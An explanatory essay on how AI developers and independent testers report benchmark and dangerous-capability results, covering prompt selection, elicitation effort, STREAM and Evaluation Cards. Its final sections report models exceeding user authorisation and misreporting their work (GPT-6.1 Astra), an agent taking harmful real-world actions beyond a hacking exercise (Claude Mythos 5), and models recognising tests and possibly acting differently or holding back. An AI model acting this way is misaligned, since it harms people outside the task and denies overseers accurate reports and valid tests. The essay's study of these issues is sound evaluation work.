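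OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI tested that version and reported a score of about 10 per cent, close to the lower score in OpenAI's chart. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's higher score might have come from more computation, better supporting software or a different collection of problems, since OpenAI's test used 180 problems and Epoch's used 290. With that many problems, chance alone is not a plausible explanation, but the larger collection may have been harder.

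The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark in December, said that the released o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use, so its benchmark results might differ. That is a sensible way to build a product, but customers who bought o3 with the 25 per cent score in mind were relying on a result from a system they could not buy. The same was true of the version of Maverick that Meta submitted to Chatbot Arena.

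OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI first disclosed this on the day OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians had written their problems without knowing about the funding. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back for checking. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material it could access. Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, said that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

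None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Epoch published a much lower score for its funder's model, which suggests that the funding did not control its testing. But a company that can see the questions can learn which methods work on them without training on the answers. Epoch's held-back problems were a good safeguard, and a score on those alone would have been more convincing than the one OpenAI announced.

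### About 40 plausible prompts for each task

These three cases became famous because people noticed them, so they can't show how often an announced score is flattering. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied embedding models more systematically. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find texts with similar meanings. Many accept a short instruction about the task, and the main public leaderboard, MTEB, uses one instruction per task, which the developer may supply.

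Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six models on 11 datasets covering search, classification, grouping and similarity of meaning. They asked three language models to write 15 instructions each for every dataset, then removed near-duplicates, leaving 38 to 45 instructions per dataset. One researcher read 100 instructions and judged them all acceptable. The researchers then ran every model with every instruction and compared the results with the leaderboard scores.

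For most of the models, published scores tended to be above the median for these instructions. The standard deviation was typically a modest 2 to 6 per cent of the average score, but it was 30 to 45 per cent for a few combinations of model and task. One task was to identify Amazon reviews that describe something that did not happen, such as a buyer wishing they had loved a product. Qwen3 scored 0.93 out of 1 when the instruction mentioned "counterfactual detection", but 0.67 when it asked only for "a classification label". The second instruction omitted what the model should look for, so some of the measured sensitivity comes from vague instructions that a careful user would improve.

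Some published scores were too low. The BGE family of models was tested with the same instruction on every task, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages", even when the task was to classify tweets. Its published scores on several tasks were near the bottom of the range, so the developer probably didn't choose that instruction to make the models look better.

A score above the median also doesn't prove that a developer selected it. Developers may train a model with particular instructions, and it will then work best with those. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress that scores can be inflated without any intent to deceive. A developer tries several instructions while building a model, keeps the one that works best and reports the score. Each step is sensible, but the published score is higher than most users would get with their own instructions.

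The effect on rankings depends heavily on who chooses the instructions for the other models. In the article, one model, bge-large, rose from fifth to third when it alone got its best instructions. In the appendix, where Kostiuk and Enevoldsen repeatedly resampled the tasks and instructions, bge-large stayed at about fourth, while the smallest model moved from between fifth and sixth to about fourth. But if one model got its best instructions and the rest got their worst, any of the six could come first or very close to it.

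The second arrangement could happen in a launch announcement, where one company may test all the models, but not on the leaderboard, where developers control only their own instructions. A company could spend months on its own model's prompts and an afternoon on everyone else's, much as doctors in the invented blood-pressure trial could adjust the dose of only one pill. Few companies would deliberately pick the worst prompts for their rivals.

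The study covers small models, English text and one kind of AI system, so its figures may not apply to the large models that companies advertise for conversation and programming.

### Best settings and equal settings

Developers can reasonably argue that a launch score should show what the product can do. Serious users also look for good prompts, give the model tools and let it run longer on hard problems. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that trying even a few instructions could raise scores by up to 10 percentage points with almost no extra effort. A test that excludes these methods may underestimate what users will get.

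Testing models with the same settings can also be unfair, just as comparing two statins at the same milligram dose can be. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another, and a fixed limit on answer length disadvantages a model that reasons at length.

The defence works best when users can obtain the same settings. When Google announced Gemini's score, thezvi wondered when ordinary users could switch on the 32-answer method. It also matters whether the rival model had a similar chance to do well. A company that wants to show each model at its best could ask the rival's maker for recommended settings, as Heres and colleagues suggested for doses in antipsychotic trials.

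Independent testers usually prefer uniform conditions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using no worked examples and the same randomness setting throughout. For benchmarks scored by exact match, they told the models to reply in a fixed form, such as a number alone. This makes the comparison consistent, but it may hold back models that do better when they write out their reasoning.

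Even when all models are tested under the same conditions, developers can still choose which benchmarks to use. Desai and colleagues found that, in some cases, tests with the same answer format ranked models more similarly than tests of the same ability did. The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result in commercial model releases. But rankings by that score were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning. Surrogate outcomes in drug trials present a similar problem.

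Developers and outsiders rarely both report results for the same model on the same benchmark. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only the developer or only outsiders had reported results. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the project's 5 per cent threshold. These differences don't show which score was right, and the threshold takes no account of chance. On a benchmark with 100 questions, a gap of that size means little. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post from ISED, calculates that a model with 83 right answers out of 100 has a confidence interval from 74 to 89 per cent.

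### What NIST and Evaluation Cards ask developers to disclose

NIST, the US standards agency, released AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) named developers, companies that use AI and independent testers as its main audience, and invited comments until the end of March.

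The draft asks evaluators to state what they are trying to measure, record settings such as the number of attempts per question, estimate the uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test. It also suggests publishing results for individual questions, and it describes the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Transcripts would let outsiders check whether a model had looked up the answers. According to the Princeton comment, the draft treats comparability and best performance as separate aims of test design, so a developer could follow the guidance while pursuing either.

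The Princeton researchers ran each task five times, and argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement instead of a choice about cost. An agent that solves 70 per cent of its tasks may fail on the same 30 per cent every time, or on different ones each time. The average is the same in both cases, but users can learn which tasks to avoid only if the failures are consistent.

International guidance followed in July from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI testing bodies. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. The Canadian post, part of a series by the same network, adds that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest. Following that advice would have required an earlier statement about FrontierMath.

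Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards project shows readers what a published result leaves out. Its team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who conduct or use evaluations. For a result to count as reproducible, the record must give at least the model's randomness setting and the maximum length of its answers. For tests of agents, the record must also give the supporting software, the plan for the evaluation and its limits. Other fields cover who ran the test, how the scoring works and the benchmark's known weaknesses. The project awards no grades, but it lists the missing fields next to the score.

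Reporting fell short of this standard for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, because at least one of the basic fields was missing. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers filled in none of the basic fields, while outsiders filled in 16.6 per cent on average.

These figures probably overstate how much developers hide. The project gathers many results by automatic conversion and from leaderboards, so it may miss a setting that a company mentions only in a footnote. But its minimum fields leave out some of the details that mattered most in the three famous cases. A record could include Grok 3's randomness setting and answer length but omit the fact that xAI had pooled 64 answers.

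A fully disclosed comparison can still be unfair, as can one in a drug trial that meets the CONSORT checklist. Google's note about different prompting techniques was accurate, and xAI's chart marked the pooled scores, but in both cases readers needed the other model's score under the same conditions. OpenAI gave a more useful footnote when it announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It reported 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, after leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on its computers. It added in the footnote that the score would be 52.1 per cent if all 23 counted as failures.

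## Elicitation and scoring in AI developers' tests for dangerous abilities

AI developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a new model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by guiding a novice through producing a virus or by breaking into computer networks. Developers publish the results in a model report, often called a system card, and a high score may require them to add safeguards. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities, but that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 did not need strong safeguards because it had stayed below the company's thresholds. A developer can therefore benefit from a low score, and putting too little effort into the test can produce one.

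A drug trial that is too small or too short can miss a harm in the same way. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. A trial that gives it to 300 patients has a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of recording no cases. The company can then truthfully report that it looked for liver failure and found none. It can report the same if the trial ends before the damage develops.

### How a test can miss a dangerous ability

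Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. If a model could answer 60 per cent of the biology questions in a test but refuses half of them, it will score about 30 per cent. That score may fairly estimate what an ordinary user would get, but not what someone could get after finding a way round the refusals. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Removing the safeguards doesn't always raise the score. In two chemical and biological tests of one OpenAI model, the version with safeguards did better, perhaps because training a model to stop refusing can damage its other abilities.

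The tested model may also be an early version. Training often continues until shortly before release, and an earlier version is often less capable than the one the public gets.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research tasks, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72 (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*). OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt on such tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, reasoning that developers can probably improve a model that succeeds one time in ten until it succeeds much more often.

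Tools and supporting software can make as much difference. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors developers' safety work, describes a set of cyberattack tests on which a Meta model scored 5 per cent. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score rose to 100 per cent. Meta was correct that the model was not dangerous, but its tests could not support that conclusion.

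A second case compares two testers of the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the next version, Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation effort may not explain all of the difference between testers. Stein-Perlman also admits to cherry-picking these examples, so they show how large the effect of elicitation can be but not its typical size.

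Good elicitation takes skilled people a long time. They have to read records of what the model did, notice when it failed for a trivial reason such as a badly formatted answer, and fix the problem before the real test. In the example answer that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers to copy, six researchers spend eight weeks on this. Real testers may have much less time. Some told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release than they used to (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A rushed test will tend to underestimate a model's abilities, even if nobody intends that.

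McCaslin and colleagues also invented some results to show how a developer should report different test conditions:

| Conditions for the invented model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard software and limits | 47.3% |
| Better supporting software | 52.6% |
| Better software, longer limits and the best of five attempts | 63.7% |

In another of their examples, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. If that threshold applied here, a developer that stopped at either of the first two rows could rule out the ability, while one that continued to the third would have to investigate further. All three scores are accurate, as were all the cholesterol readings in the invented statin trials.

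### Thresholds, baselines and answer formats

A developer also has to decide what score would be worrying. If it decides after seeing the results, it can set the threshold just above the model's score. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to state the threshold and say whether they set it before the test. A threshold set in advance can still be so high that only an extremely dangerous model would reach it.

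Many thresholds compare a model's score with people's scores on the same test, so the result can depend on which people the developer chooses. Suppose a model answers 55 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, biologists from other fields answer 50 per cent, and virologists answer 65 per cent. The developer can report that the model is "below expert level" only if it compares the model with the virologists. That comparison may be right if the worry is that the model could replace a specialist, but it is wrong if the worry is that a novice could use the model to work at the level of an ordinary biologist.

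A developer can also leave human scores out of a comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level on these questions. The added comparison is also flawed, because the experts answered a harder version of one test than Gemini did.

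That test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. It also provides the clearest measured case of a scoring choice that hid an improvement. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer:

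| Version of the test | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all the correct answers | 35% | 44% |

On the easier version of the test, which OpenAI used, the new model looked no better at virology than the old one. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the highest score that version allowed. Scores were lower on the harder version, but the new model beat the old one by 9 percentage points. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it. The report also stated which version OpenAI had used, but few readers would have known why that mattered.

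Many other biology tests are now too easy to be informative. Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below expert level in early 2023 but had since reached near-perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests. Some of the questions are more like a science quiz than laboratory work. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the ability being tested, but passing doesn't show that a model has it, so a developer whose model passes needs other evidence before it can call the model safe.

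### STREAM and the model reports of spring 2025

STREAM is a checklist for model reports, much as CONSORT is for articles on randomised trials. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies. They cite CONSORT as a precedent, and Merck's handling of the heart risks of rofecoxib as a warning. The first version has 28 criteria for written tests of chemical and biological abilities, in six groups:

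- what threat the test is about, and what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out
- how the questions, answers and marking work
- elicitation
- the model's scores, with their uncertainty
- the human or other baseline
- how the developer interpreted the results

Three criteria concern elicitation. The developer should state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, and what it did to get the model's best performance. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. To earn the full point for the third, it must describe the developer's prompts, tools, limits on computation and any extra training. Developers may leave out details that could help an attacker, provided an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report.

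A weak test can satisfy STREAM if it is fully reported, just as a weak trial can satisfy CONSORT. A developer that gave its model one attempt, no tools and an afternoon of preparation could score full marks by describing this in detail. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the score to judge whether a model is safe.

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues applied the criteria to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their main models, or too little to assess.

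The reports varied even from one test to the next. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one of o3's tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. In the overall comparison, 16 of the 23 criteria were each met at least partly by at least one company, so each company could improve by copying the others. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology score but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

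No report met any of the remaining seven criteria, even in part, including the one that called for a detailed description of elicitation. The companies gave some basic information about elicitation, but not enough for a reader to tell whether a low score reflected the model's limits or too little effort by the testers. No report included a sample question or specified what combination of results would have led the company to a different conclusion.

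Reed and colleagues suggest innocent reasons for these gaps. Details of elicitation might help attackers or competitors, and a company that weighs many kinds of evidence together may find it hard to say in advance what would change its mind. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies and considered any objections before finishing. But they had helped write the standard they applied, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently. Their sample is now old, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

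STREAM does not cover everything a reader might want to know about the evaluators. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

### The AI Lab Watch critique and the replies to it

Stein-Perlman's main complaint, published in June 2025, is about developers' reasoning rather than their elicitation. Developers reported high scores and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

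In its report on o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its threshold for high risk. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test could measure little further improvement, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. OpenAI did not say what result would have put the model over the threshold. It also relied on weak performance in professional-level hacking exercises to rule out dangerous cyber abilities, although its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of them.

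Anthropic treated one biology test inconsistently. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said the test had become so easy that it could not rule out dangerous abilities. For Claude 4, it reported that the models scored below the threshold on the same test and did not mention its earlier view. Stein-Perlman allows that companies may have had good, unpublished reasons for some decisions of this kind.

The conclusions could still be right, because a model may answer written questions better than a virologist and yet be little use to a novice who has never handled a pipette. But a developer that believes this should say so and explain what its written tests are for. Without that explanation, it is like a drug company that records a worrying number of abnormal liver readings and writes only that the drug is safe for the liver.

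The comments under the post include no identifiable reply from a developer. One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that the tests exaggerate how useful a model would be in practice because they don't require it to remember things over long periods or learn as it works. But the reader could not see why, on that view, Anthropic considered Opus 4 potentially dangerous but not Sonnet 4. In another comment, Stein-Perlman doubted that test results would much influence companies' safeguards or release decisions.

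### Results that did not suit the developer

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence against that prediction. In August the company said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it announced that the model was its first to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

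OpenAI would not have published this finding if it had only wanted low scores, but its interests were mixed. The finding brought delays and expensive safeguards, and it also showed customers that the model was extremely powerful. OpenAI still released the model, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

Three weeks later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool, in October 2026. On 28 September CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the plan because its own researchers had raised concerns. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them,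 according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its own unfavourable results even when doing so hurts its own interests. It is weaker evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations, because the model failed tests of its behaviour, in which a high score benefits the developer. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to care about those tests, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work inaccurately. The company was also under scrutiny after disclosing that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended.

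Anthropic has also published unfavourable findings. In October 2026 it examined how its Claude Mythos 5 had behaved in a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic deserves only partial credit for disclosing this, because AISI had already made the incident public in August.

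The system card for GPT-6 Astra shows that a current report can disclose a lot and still need careful reading. OpenAI lists its corrections at the top, including revised scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. It also gives confidence intervals for its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It ran these tests without the extra safeguards that protect the public product, which made the tests harder for the model to pass.

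Astra refused more often than OpenAI's earlier models on the same tests. But the prompts came from AI systems that OpenAI had instructed to defeat the earlier models, which put those models at a disadvantage. A drug company gets a similar advantage when it recruits patients whom the older drug has already failed to help. OpenAI points out this problem, and half of the prompts came from an attacking system that it had not used to train Astra. Astra may well be harder to jailbreak, but its lead on these prompts is a poor guide to how much harder.

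Outsiders can count only the unfavourable results that companies publish. These results show that developers sometimes find and report problems, but they can't show how often developers missed problems because their tests were weak.

### When a model recognises the test

An AI model can sometimes notice that a situation looks artificial and act differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A drug can't respond to being tested, and although patients know they are in a trial, blinding keeps their expectations from favouring either group.

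Models now commonly consider that they might be being tested. In tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. In its own report on the model, Anthropic tried to measure whether the model acted on this awareness, as LessWrong user cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during an automated audit, and an AI judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped its behaviour. The score was high in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

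The user objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the audit's results for the effect. Tests for dangerous abilities could have the same problem, because if a model recognised the test and held back, more attempts and better tools would not necessarily reveal what it could do.

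Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. AISI investigated the Mythos 5 incident by recreating the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

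A developer could use this to explain away an unwelcome result by arguing that the model thought nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. In the original incident, the model's targets were real.
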